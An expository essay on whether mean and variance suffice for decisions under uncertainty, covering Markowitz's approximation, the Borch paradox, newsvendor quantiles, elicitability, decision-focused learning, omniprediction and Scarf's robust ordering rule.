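Mean and variance are enough to compare all distributions only if the utility function is quadratic or linear, and if it is linear, the mean alone is enough. *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility*, a 2011 paper by David Johnstone and Dennis Lindley, proves this. Suppose one ticket pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars with equal chances, and another pays the same amounts with chances of 20%, 40%, 10% and 30%. Both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25, so anyone who uses only those two numbers must value them equally. That requires the utility function u to satisfy −u(0) + 3u(1) − 3u(2) + u(3) = 0. The same must hold for any starting amount and any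 spacing between the prizes. A smooth function that meets all those conditions has a third derivative of zero everywhere, so it is at most quadratic.

Mean and variance can also be enough if we restrict the distributions instead of the utility function. Suppose every option has the form μ + σZ, where Z has the same distribution for all of them and only the location μ and scale σ differ. Expected utility is then the average of u(μ + σZ), which depends only on μ and σ, whatever the utility function. The economist Jack Meyer developed this condition in 1987. Z can have any amount of skew, as long as every option has the same skew. The two river forecasts for the levee town did not meet this condition, because one was a bell curve and the other had only two possible heights.

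Investors face a further difficulty because they combine assets, and a portfolio's returns may have a differently shaped distribution from those of its assets. Martin Feldstein pointed out in 1969 that mean and variance are therefore not enough when returns are lognormal. Two numbers determine each lognormal distribution, but the return on a portfolio of two lognormal assets is not lognormal. Chamberlain (1983), in *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean--Variance utility functions*, worked out which distributions do make mean and variance enough. The best known are the elliptical distributions, which include the normal and some with much heavier tails. The returns on all portfolios of jointly elliptical assets have the same symmetric shape.

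Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer (2021) argue in *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed* that many people were wrong to reject mean–variance analysis because stock returns are often skewed. If investors can also hold a risk-free asset, the mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a particular "skew-elliptical" distribution, which allows skewness.

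Mean and variance can determine a portfolio's whole return distribution even when portfolios differ in how skewed they are. Suppose each asset's return above the risk-free rate is its exposure to one skewed market factor plus some symmetric noise, and the factor has a positive mean. A portfolio's average excess return then gives its total exposure to the factor, and any variance the factor doesn't account for must come from the noise. The exposure and the noise variance together determine the distribution.

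Schuhmacher and colleagues could not reject their distribution for typical portfolios of common stocks and popular alternative investments. This is only limited support for the distribution, because a test can fail to reject a false model when the data are few or noisy. The condition is also strict, because it ties an asset's skewness closely to its average return. The later *Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023) adds that where the condition holds, many other risk measures lead to the same best portfolios as variance, so replacing variance with a measure of downside risk, as critics propose, would not improve the choice of portfolio.

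### Markowitz's approximation

Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls it a common mistake to say that his method assumes normal returns or quadratic utility. Either assumption would justify the method, but neither is necessary. In his view, the method needs only that a careful choice based on mean and variance comes close to maximising expected utility for a wide range of risk-averse investors.

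His argument starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth curve near a point by using its slope and curvature there. Let R be a portfolio's return, E its mean and V its variance. Expanding the utility function U around E gives

U(R) = U(E) + U′(E)(R − E) + ½U″(E)(R − E)² + ⅙U‴(E)(R − E)³ + …

Now average both sides. The second term disappears, because returns are on average no higher or lower than their mean. The average of (R − E)² is the variance, so

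expected utility ≈ U(E) + ½U″(E)V

The approximation does not require a normal distribution. The distribution's shape first matters in the cubic term, which depends on skewness, and the approximation is good if that term and the later ones are small.

Suppose an investor has logarithmic utility, U(R) = log(1 + R), and holds a fund that is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10%. The mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 20%. True expected utility is 0.0785, and the mean-variance formula gives 0.0788. If the fund is equally likely to gain 100% or lose 80%, the mean is still 10%, but true expected utility is −0.458 and the formula gives −0.239. If the fund might lose everything, true expected utility is minus infinity, but the formula still gives a finite number.

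For logarithmic utility, the terms of the expansion are powers of (R − E)/(1 + E), divided by 2, 3, 4 and so on. They shrink towards zero only if that ratio is no larger than 1 in size, so the expansion fails for outcomes that leave the investor with more than twice their expected wealth. A broad share fund will hardly ever produce such an outcome over a month, but it may over decades. *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* (Farago and Hjalmarsson, 2021) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, compounding alone makes returns positively skewed over horizons of more than five years, and that this affects the validity of Taylor expansions that investors might use to account for skewness.

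A subtler problem arises when an investor uses the formula to build a portfolio instead of ranking a fixed list of funds. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, points out that U″(E) depends on E, which changes with the portfolio, so the investor's measure of risk aversion shifts while they are choosing. Whelan instead expands around the wealth the investor would have with everything in the risk-free asset, which is fixed. The best mix of risky assets is then exactly the mean–variance one. Only the total amount to invest in that mix changes, by about 3% for US data since 1926.

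### Levy and Markowitz's test

Haim Levy and Markowitz tested how good the approximation is for real returns in *Approximating expected utility by a function of mean and variance*, first published in 1979. They treated each historical record of returns as if it were the true distribution, calculated its exact expected utility, and compared that with an approximation using only its mean and variance. Markowitz (2012) reports the correlations between the exact and approximate values in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*.

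| Returns | Utility function | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 149 investment companies, annual | log(1 + R) | 0.997 |
| 149 investment companies, annual | −exp[−3(1 + R)] | 0.949 |
| 149 investment companies, annual | −exp[−5(1 + R)] | 0.855 |
| 149 investment companies, annual | −exp[−10(1 + R)] | 0.447 |
| 97 single stocks, annual | log(1 + R) | 0.880 |
| 97 single stocks, monthly | log(1 + R) | 0.995 |
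| 19 portfolios of five or six stocks, annual | log(1 + R) | 0.998 |

We would expect this pattern from the Taylor argument. The approximation is noticeably worse for the annual returns of single stocks, which vary widely. Shortening the period to a month, or holding five or six stocks instead of one, restores nearly all of the accuracy.

The 0.447 is for an exponential utility function with very strong risk aversion, and Markowitz replies that hardly any investor has such preferences. Someone with this function would prefer a certain return of 10% to a coin toss between no gain and a blank check. No prize can raise utility above zero, so the coin toss has an expected utility at most halfway between the utility of no gain and zero. Any certain return above 6.9% has a higher utility than that.

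This reply works well for people investing their savings. It is less convincing at a risk-aversion coefficient of 5, where the correlation has already dropped to 0.855 and a certain return of 13.9% is enough to beat the blank check, which is odd but not quite as absurd. The reply also turns a claim about distributions into a claim about preferences. A company that goes bankrupt if it misses a debt payment may reasonably care a lot about avoiding a shortfall and very little about a windfall.

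Correlation is also an indirect measure, because an investor buys the fund at the top of the list, and a high correlation over 149 funds doesn't guarantee that the approximation puts the right one there. In *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization*, Kroll, Levy and Markowitz (1984) moved closer to the actual decision by letting the investor choose among infinitely many portfolios. They also proposed a better measure, the share of the possible improvement over a naive portfolio that the mean–variance choice achieves.

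### Later tests

Whelan applied that measure to US returns from July 1926 to February 2026. He compared a rule that uses only means, variances and covariances with the portfolio that would have maximised average utility over the whole record. For a mix of stocks and bonds, the rule missed 0.6% or less of the possible gain over an equal split at moderate risk aversion (coefficients of 2 and 3), and 4.9% under logarithmic utility. For ten industry portfolios, it missed between 0.9% and 2.5% at coefficients from 2 to 5.

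The ten-industry test broke down under logarithmic utility. The rule recommended risky holdings of more than four times the investor's wealth, which in some months would have left the investor in debt. Markowitz cites Robert Grauer's 1986 warning that the approximation can do badly for highly leveraged portfolios. Whelan's other results are impressive, but they come from monthly returns on broad groups of assets, the conditions under which Levy and Markowitz had already found the approximation most accurate.

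Most other studies point the same way. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical returns and found that the portfolios that maximised logarithmic utility were in many cases virtually identical to mean–variance ones. Markowitz reports that Walter Hlawitschka got good approximations in 1994 even for portfolios of ten call options, whose individual payoffs are very lopsided. Markowitz also says that an opposing 1976 study by Otto Loistl entered a 30% gain as 30 instead of 0.3, and any local approximation would fail with returns that large.

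Levy (2026), in *The Mean-Variance Paradigm Is Almost Universal*, finds that an investor who chooses from the mean–variance frontier, the set of portfolios with the least variance for each average return, loses a negligible amount even when returns are skewed and the horizon is long. This is compatible with Farago and Hjalmarsson's result, because a Taylor formula may badly misstate the expected utility of a thirty-year investment even when the best portfolio lies close to the frontier. But Levy's result covers the smooth utility functions that economists commonly use, and it may not extend to an investor whose utility has a kink or a threshold.

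A practical argument for stopping at the variance is that higher moments require many more estimates. With 100 assets, an investor has to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances, and accounting for skewness adds 171,700 skewness and coskewness terms. Lassance (2021), in *Reconciling mean-variance portfolio theory with non-Gaussian returns*, optimised an objective that includes higher moments such as skewness but considered only portfolios on the mean–variance frontier. Out of sample, these portfolios had better risk-adjusted returns and better higher moments than portfolios that optimised the same objective without the restriction. The unrestricted portfolios are better in theory, but errors in estimating so many quantities more than cancelled the advantage.

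### The Borch paradox

The best-known attack on mean–variance reasoning targets its logic rather than its accuracy. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch published it in 1969, and Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, reconstruct it with two lottery tickets. Suppose an investor claims to be indifferent between any prospect with mean 10 and variance 225 and any prospect with mean 20 and variance 625. Ticket A, which pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, has the first mean and variance. Ticket B, which pays 45 or −5 with equal chances, has the second. But nobody could be indifferent between them, because B loses the same amount as A, equally often, and pays more when it wins.

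Borch showed how to construct such tickets for any two pairs in which the riskier prospect has the higher mean. On a graph of mean against standard deviation, a straight line through both pairs, extended back to zero risk, gives the bad outcome that the two tickets share, which is −5 in this case. He concluded that indifference curves based on mean and variance, which join prospects that an investor likes equally, cannot exist.

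The problem also affects the simplest mean–variance rule, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of variance from the mean. Suppose the penalty is 0.05, and a free ticket pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The mean is 10 and the variance is 900, so the score is 10 − 45, or −35. Refusing the ticket scores 0, so the rule rejects it even though it cannot lose money. If the prize were only 20, the score would be 2 − 1.8, or 0.2, and the rule would accept the ticket, so raising the prize from 20 to 100 makes the ticket worse under this rule.

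These choices violate first-order stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amount it is more likely to. Everyone who prefers more money to less should choose the dominant prospect. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* notes that people seldom choose dominated prospects in experiments, and proposes replacing variance with a measure based on how far utility falls below its average.

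Defenders of mean–variance analysis have replied in several ways. In 1977, David Baron argued that a pure mean–variance investor must have quadratic utility, and that Borch's tickets pay out in the region where that utility is falling. In the example, the investor is indifferent between the tickets only if utility peaks at 35, so that winning 45 is exactly as good as winning 25. If no prospect can pay more than 35, the paradox disappears. This is correct, but Johnstone and Lindley observe that it excludes the high payoffs that may interest an investor most. The limit must also apply to every possible payoff, since a prospect with a modest mean can still have one very large prize.

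Baron also argued, following John Chipman, that investors can often treat all returns as normal. For normal returns, a variance penalty of 0.05 is exactly right for an investor with utility 1 − exp(−0.1x). But the free ticket's return is not normal. Expected utility calculated from its actual distribution gives a value of about 1.05 for the same investor, so the penalty rule's value of −35 is wrong.

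Random mixtures are a problem for this defence, because a prospect that gives one normal return or another, depending on a coin toss, is usually not normal. Chipman and Baron reply that a risk-averse investor can ignore such mixtures, since holding some of each asset is always better than letting a coin decide between them. But this works only for assets that the investor can buy separately. A company's profit may follow one distribution if it wins a lawsuit and another if it loses, and an investor cannot buy some of each.

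Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat suggested that the investor first discard every dominated option and then apply the mean–variance rule to the rest. The investor would then accept the free ticket, because refusing it is a dominated option. But if the ticket costs one cent, refusing is no longer dominated, since a buyer might lose the cent. The ticket's score is still about −35, so the investor would turn down a one-in-ten chance of 100 for a cent. Checking for dominance also requires the whole distribution of every option, which the mean–variance approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

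Markowitz's approximation gives a better answer. For someone with logarithmic utility and wealth W, the right penalty per unit of variance is about 1/(2W). A penalty of 0.05 therefore suits a person whose entire wealth is 10, and a ticket that might multiply their wealth by eleven is far outside the range where the approximation works. For an investor with wealth of 100,000, the total penalty on the same ticket is less than half a cent, so they should value it at almost exactly its mean of 10. The paradox is therefore harmless when each gamble is small compared with the decision maker's wealth. That condition fails for a farmer with one uninsured crop or a small company awaiting the verdict in a lawsuit that could close it.

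## The case for forecasting only what the decision uses

A shop that knows its costs can work out which feature of the demand distribution its order depends on, often a single number. A forecaster working only for that shop can ignore the rest of the distribution, including its variance. Operations researchers usually make this case with the newsvendor problem.

### One order, one quantile

*Betting on Uncertain Demand*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of O'Neill, which sells surfing wetsuits. O'Neill has to order one model from its supplier months before the spring season, at $110 a suit. It sells the suits for $190 and any leftovers for $90. Ordering one suit too few therefore costs $80 in lost profit, and ordering one too many costs $20.

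O'Neill's initial forecast is 3,200 suits. The slides turn this number into a distribution using 33 products from the previous season, for which demand ranged from 25% to 160% of their forecasts. The ratio of demand to forecast had an average of 0.9975 and a standard deviation of 0.369. Multiplying both by 3,200 gives a mean of 3,192 suits and a standard deviation of 1,181, which the slides use as the parameters of a normal distribution.

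To find the best order, imagine adding suits one at a time. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is Q or less. The Qth suit is left over with a probability of about F(Q), which loses $20, and otherwise it sells, which earns $80. It is worth ordering as long as

80 × (1 − F(Q)) > 20 × F(Q)

Ordering another unit is worthwhile while F(Q) is below 80/(80 + 20), or 0.8, so the best order is the 0.8 quantile of demand. For any shortage cost Cu and leftover cost Co, the best order is the quantile at level Cu/(Cu + Co), which is called the critical fractile.

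The 0.8 quantile of O'Neill's normal curve is about 4,186 suits. (The slides get 4,196 because they round up in a printed table.) Ordering 4,186 suits earns about $222,000 on average, while ordering the mean earns about $208,000. The mean is therefore the wrong number to order, but O'Neill doesn't need the whole distribution either. Demand exceeds 4,186 one time in five, and whether it then reaches 5,000 or 50,000 doesn't change the order, because each further suit has at most a 20% chance of selling.

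The 0.8 quantile does not determine how much money the order will make. Each suit earns $80 if it sells and $100 less if it doesn't, so the average profit from ordering Q suits is 80Q minus 100 times the average number left over. At the best order, demand is Q or less 80% of the time. If m is the average demand in those cases, the average number left over is 0.8 × (Q − m), and the average profit is 80m. Here m is about 2,779 suits, which gives the $222,000. If launching the suit costs $215,000, O'Neill needs to know m to decide whether to launch, and it can't get m from the quantile alone.

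### Each loss picks its own number

Squared error makes the mean the best guess, and absolute error makes it the median. The newsvendor's cost is a tilted absolute error, which charges different rates for guesses that are too high and too low. For a guess x, an outcome y and a level α between 0 and 1, it is

(1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y)

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the guess is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.8, each unit too high costs 0.2 and each unit too low costs 0.8, which are O'Neill's costs divided by $100. The best guess is the α quantile.

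A forecaster who doesn't know which score will be used can look much worse than they are. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts each day's true mean. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. A fourth forecaster knows what the statistician knows and also which score will be used. Lower scores are better.

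| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Told the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on two of the four scores, and the optimist beats the statistician on a third. The statistician reports the mean, which is the best forecast only under squared error. The best forecast is 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, 2.366 times the mean when the score divides the error by the forecast, and as close to zero as possible when the score divides the error by the outcome.

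That last score, the absolute percentage error, is common in business. In three surveys published from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the forecast that minimises the expected percentage error is 50. A company that judges its forecasters by this score therefore gives them a reason to forecast low, probably without meaning to.

Gneiting concludes that anyone who wants a single number should either tell the forecaster how the forecast will be scored, as Patton also recommends, or name the feature of the distribution they want. Ehm and colleagues object that it is "rarely evident" which feature a forecaster should report. In O'Neill's case, though, the prices of the suit determine the feature.

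### Features that no score can test alone

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports that feature correctly. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, but some features, such as the variance, are not.

No such score can exist for the variance. If one did, 0 would be the best report for a quantity certain to be 0 and for a quantity certain to be 100, since both have a variance of 0. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the quantity is 0 or 100. The expected score of any report is the average of its scores in the two certain cases, so 0 would still be the best report, even though the variance is now 2,500.

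Expected shortfall, a popular measure of financial risk, fails the same test. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. One investment is certain to lose $10. Another has a 5% chance of losing $20 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of $10 over the worst 10% of cases. If a coin toss decides between them, there is a 2.5% chance of losing $20 and a 50% chance of losing $10, and the expected shortfall rises to $12.50. Gneiting proved the general result and therefore questioned the use of expected shortfall as a predictive measure of risk.

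Scoring becomes possible when the forecaster reports a second number as well. For a mean m and a variance v, one score that works is

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²

The first term is lowest on average when m is the mean. The second is lowest on average when v + m² equals the average of y², which makes v the variance when m is the mean.

Expected shortfall needs a quantile beside it. Let q be a guess at the 0.9 quantile, and define w = q + 10 × max(0, y − q). The average of w is lowest when q is the 0.9 quantile, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall over the worst 10% of cases. If the expected shortfall is positive, a forecaster who reports q and a shortfall of e can be given the score

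log e + w/e

For any e, a lower average w gives a better score, so the best q is the true quantile. With q set to that quantile, the best e is the average of w, which is the expected shortfall. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that this pair is elicitable under mild conditions. Their proof refuted a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash that such pairs are generally elicitable only if they relabel elicitable features, as the mean and variance relabel the averages of y and y².

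*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), a thesis, explains that the variance and expected shortfall are both the average score left over when a forecaster gives the best possible guess at another quantity, which is the mean for the variance and the quantile for expected shortfall. It also points out that forecasts of either measure can be compared only when they are made jointly with forecasts of that other quantity. If a bank publishes an expected shortfall without the quantile (called "value at risk" in finance), nobody can rank its forecasts against a rival's. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, propose using the joint score for that comparison.

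If a decision depends on the average of a tail, the forecast therefore needs at least two numbers to be checkable against outcomes. O'Neill's m is also a tail average, over the lower 80% of demand, so the forecaster should report it with the 0.8 quantile.

### Training a forecast on the cost of its mistakes

After choosing which feature to forecast, we still have to choose how to build the forecasting model. Every model makes errors, but only some lead to a worse decision. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) propose training the model specifically to avoid the ones that do.

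Elmachtoub and Grigas consider problems such as finding the quickest route through a road network, where the total to be minimised is a sum of uncertain quantities. The mean travel time on each road is then enough to choose the route that is quickest on average. The usual procedure is to fit a model that minimises the squared error of the travel times, then pass its forecasts to a route-finding program. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead judge a forecast by how much longer the chosen route actually takes than the quickest one. They call this difference the SPO loss, after the title of their paper, "Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'".

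Suppose road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40. With a forecast of 39 minutes for A and 31 for B, each error is 9 minutes, but the driver chooses B, which takes 10 minutes longer. A forecast of 10 minutes for A and 80 for B is far less accurate, but the driver chooses A, so the SPO loss is zero.

The SPO loss is hard to train on. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the route the same and only occasionally switches it, so the loss has zero slope almost everywhere, and training methods that improve a model in small steps need a slope. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a substitute, SPO+, which is convex and never lower than the SPO loss. With these two roads, SPO+ equals 10 − 2g, or zero if that is negative, where g is the number of minutes by which the forecast makes B slower than A. The first forecast has g = −8 and a loss of 26, and the second has a loss of zero. A forecast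 of 34 for A and 36 for B leads to the right road but still has a loss of 6, because the margin is only 2 minutes.

SPO+ can have an advantage over least squares only when the model is wrong or the data are limited. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, least squares recovers the mean travel times, which are enough to find the best route. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ also recovers the means if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean and one decision is clearly best. Least squares doesn't need the symmetry assumption.

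They tested this on simulated journeys across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads, where five features determined the average travel times. The models trained with SPO+ or least squares were all linear, and they made these models increasingly wrong by raising the true relationship to higher powers, from 1 to 8. When the power was 1 or 2, the two methods performed about equally well, and least squares was slightly better with noisy data. At higher powers, SPO+ was generally the best. It also beat random forests, which can learn curved relationships, except with 5,000 training examples, when the two were about equal. A simulated portfolio problem with 50 assets gave a similar pattern, although the linear model had to be more badly wrong before SPO+ did better.

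These results are good evidence that the method works as intended, but the researchers chose how wrong the linear models would be, so we can't infer how large the gain would be on real roads. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, applied the idea to decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees trained on decision cost were much simpler and led to better decisions than trees trained on prediction error.

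The method's main weakness is that it assumes the set of possible decisions is fixed and known. Suppose a new toll on road A is worth 20 minutes to the driver. A now costs the equivalent of 50 minutes and B costs 40, so B is better. The forecast of 10 and 80, which led to the right choice before the toll, still favours A, at 30 minutes against 80. A more conventional forecast of 32 and 37 now favours B, at 37 minutes against 52. The forecast of 10 and 80 also doesn't help a driver decide when to leave home.

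Retraining can help when costs drift. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) gives a version of SPO+ that adjusts the model after each observed cost, but its set of possible decisions also stays the same. Elmachtoub and Grigas left uncertain constraints and nonlinear costs to later work. The newsvendor's cost is nonlinear in demand because it changes direction where demand equals the quantity ordered.

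### How many numbers serve many losses

Few shops face one set of costs for ever. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, imagine a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes from day to day. If demand is y and the retailer stocks t, the loss is

c·t − min(t, y)

A missed sale costs 1 − c and a leftover costs c, so the critical fractile is 1 − c. The retailer needs the 0.7 quantile when the wholesale price is 30 cents and the 0.4 quantile when it is 60 cents. If the wholesale price can be anything from $0 to $1, an exact answer requires every quantile, as it did for bettors facing all possible odds.

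An approximate answer may take much less. Gopalan and colleagues call a set of averages sufficient for a family of losses if those averages are enough to find a nearly best action for every loss in the family. For the loss (y − t)^p with p even, the first p moments are sufficient, meaning the averages of y, y² and so on up to y^p. For example, the average of (y − t)⁴ is

E[y⁴] − 4t·E[y³] + 6t²·E[y²] − 4t³·E[y] + t⁴

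where E stands for the average. The fourth moment doesn't multiply t, so it affects the size of the loss but not the best action. Someone with this loss therefore needs the first three moments to choose well, which amounts to the mean, the variance and the skewness. The mean and variance therefore already fall short at the fourth power.

A much broader family is the Lipschitz losses, which never change by more than the outcome does. If the outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a forecaster can divide that range into intervals of width ε and report the probability of each. Moving an outcome to the edge of its interval changes any of these losses by at most ε, so about 1/ε probabilities are enough to calculate the expected loss of any action to within ε. An error of 0.001, for example, takes about 1,000 probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no substantially smaller set of averages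 can achieve the same accuracy for the whole family.

For losses that are also convex in the outcome, as the retailer's is, the number of values the forecaster needs to report falls to about 1/ε^(2/3), or 100 at an error of 0.001. The proof uses the fact that any convex curve on a grid is a straight line plus a sum of hinges, which are functions that are zero up to some point and then rise steadily. The average of a hinge in demand is the average number of lost sales at the stock level where the hinge starts to rise. With 1,000 grid steps, the forecaster could report the average of every tenth hinge, or 100 averages. Measured in grid steps, any other hinge differs from the nearest one on the list by a sum of at most ten functions, each equal to 1 when demand is above some point and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster can approximate each of those functions to within 0.1, the total error is at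 most one grid step, or 0.001. Approximating all of them to that accuracy takes roughly another 100 numbers, up to logarithmic factors.

The proved upper limit is a constant times log³(1/ε)/ε^(2/3), and the logarithmic factor alone is about 330 at an error of 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that 100 numbers are enough at that error, or even that the convex family needs fewer than 1,000. If the constant is 1, the guaranteed saving starts only at errors below about 10⁻¹³. The theorem is a strong result about how the number grows as the error shrinks, but a shop can't use it to decide how many numbers to ask for.

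A real shop may need far fewer than either figure. Suppose O'Neill's supplier changes its price daily, and the forecaster gives only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At a price of $125 the critical fractile is 0.65, which is not on the list. If O'Neill orders the 0.6 quantile instead, it loses about $390 out of an average profit of $164,000, assuming the same normal curve. The list works less well at the ends. At a price of $91 the fractile is 0.99, and ordering the 0.9 quantile costs about $4,000 out of an average profit of $313,000. The loss would be larger if high demand were more likely than the normal curve implies.

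### Learning the numbers from data

Sufficient averages are useful only if someone can forecast them. Gopalan and colleagues study this problem as omniprediction, which means training one model to do well for a whole family of losses without knowing in advance which will apply. Each user then converts the model's forecast into an action for their own loss. For every loss in the family, these actions must do nearly as well as the best rule in some benchmark set, such as all linear rules. This guarantee is weaker than the one the true distribution provides, because the benchmark rules may all be poor.

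The number of averages matters because the model has to be calibrated. If a forecast consists of d averages and each can take ten values, there are 10^d possible forecasts, and the outcomes that follow each one must match it on average. The method's running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of averages, and reducing that number from 1/ε to 1/ε^(2/3) shrinks the exponent.

*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) greatly reduces the data needed by requiring forecasts to be right on average over the occasions when a user takes a given action, rather than over the occasions when the forecast takes a given value. A shop that chooses among 20 order sizes then has 20 groups of occasions to check. For a single outcome, the amount of data needed grows only as a power of 1/ε, and the losses need not be convex.

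The problem is easier when the outcome is yes or no, because one probability is then the whole distribution. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) finds that one model can serve all proper losses with almost as little data as learning for a single loss requires. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, one weighted sum of the observed features, converted into a probability by a rising curve, is enough to match the best linear rule for every loss in a broad family. With K possible outcomes, K − 1 weighted sums are always enough and sometimes necessary.

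Some families of losses have no short list. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) notes that some families cannot be approximated by any finite set of functions, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that the list can become exponentially long for some Lipschitz losses when a forecast covers many quantities at once.

### Two days with identical forecasts

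Short forecasts of many quantities can also leave out how those quantities vary together. Suppose demand on Monday is 0 or 100 with equal chances, and so is demand on Tuesday. If the same 100 customers all come on Monday or all come on Tuesday, total demand is always 100. If bad weather keeps everyone away on both days or on neither, the total is 0 or 200 with equal chances. The forecast for each day, including every quantile, is the same in both cases.

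With O'Neill's costs of $80 for a missed sale and $20 for a leftover, a shop that has to stock up once for both days should order 100 in the first case and 200 in the second. These orders earn $8,000 for certain in the first case and $6,000 on average in the second. Swapping them costs $2,000 in the first case and $3,000 in the second. Adding the 0.8 quantiles for the two days gives 200, which is right only if demand on the two days moves together.

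People often raise this objection to quantile forecasts, but it applies equally to whole distributions if the forecaster gives a separate one for each day. Scoring each day separately can't reveal the difference either. The mean–variance approach does better than both here because it includes the covariance between the days, so it gives a standard deviation for the total of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

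A short forecast is enough if the shop already knows that it will stock up once for both days. It then needs only the 0.8 quantile of the two-day total, which the forecaster can estimate directly from past totals. If deliveries might switch between daily and weekly, the forecaster has to describe how demand on different days varies together.

That description can be long, since seven days with two possible levels of demand each have 128 combinations. The data that Lu and colleagues' general method needs grows exponentially with the number of outcomes forecast together. Planners usually work with a manageable set of simulated futures instead. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, stress that these scenarios have to preserve the dependence between quantities as well as match each quantity's statistics. A shop can then add up daily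 demand in each simulated week and read off whichever quantile its delivery schedule requires.

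## The case that the shape cannot be known

Finding O'Neill's 0.8 quantile requires knowing how demand is distributed above the mean. The slides estimated this from 33 earlier products and a normal curve, but many shops have less data. *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information* (Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues, 2013) considers a retailer with 10 to 20 past sales figures. That is enough to estimate the mean fairly well, and perhaps the variance, but too little to learn much about the shape. Sceptics conclude that such a retailer should stop guessing the shape and look for an order that works tolerably well whatever the shape is.

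### Ordering for the worst distribution

Herbert Scarf proposed a rule of this kind in 1958. He assumed that the shop knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand and nothing else about it. He then looked for the order with the highest expected profit when demand follows the worst distribution that has this mean and standard deviation. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give his answer, in which r is the critical fractile:

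q = μ + (σ/2) × (2r − 1)/√(r(1 − r))

Suppose a shop expects to sell 100 coats, with a standard deviation of 50. A missed sale costs $80 and a leftover coat costs $20, so the critical fractile is 0.8. Scarf's rule gives an order of 137.5 coats, and a normal distribution gives 142.

The rule comes from finding the distribution that is worst for a given order q. Leftovers minus missed sales average q − μ under every distribution with mean μ, so the expected cost depends only on the average of leftovers plus missed sales, which is the average distance between demand and the order. The mean and standard deviation fix the average *squared* distance at σ² + (q − μ)². For a given average square, the average distance is greatest when the distance never varies. The worst distribution therefore has only two possible values of demand, one above the order and one equally far below it. Gallego and Moon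 (1993) gave a very short proof of the rule in *The distribution free newsboy problem*.

If the shop orders 137.5 coats, the worst-case distribution is a demand of 75 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2. Both demands are 62.5 coats away from the order, and the expected cost of leftovers and missed sales is $2,000. Any other order has a higher worst-case expected cost.

The rule stays close to the normal order in the middle range of critical fractiles and departs from it at the ends.

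| Critical fractile | Scarf's order | Order if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 137.5 | 142 |
| 0.95 | 203 | 182 |
| 0.99 | 346 | 216 |

At a fractile of 0.15, the very cautious advice is that the shop should order nothing, because demand might be 0 with probability 0.2 and 125 with probability 0.8. That distribution has the right mean and standard deviation, and under it even the first coat loses money on average. At 0.95 and above, the shop should order more than it would under a normal curve, because missed sales are so costly that the worst case is a rare season of very high demand.

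Critics object that nobody's demand is always either 75 or 200. Das and colleagues answer that although the two values change with the order, Scarf's orders are best at every critical fractile for a single distribution. This is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with its lower part moved to zero. For the coat shop, it implies a 1.5% chance of demand above 300, compared with 0.003% under the normal curve. They also find that when the critical fractile is high, mixing even a little heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution can make the robust order better than the one designed for the ordinary distribution.

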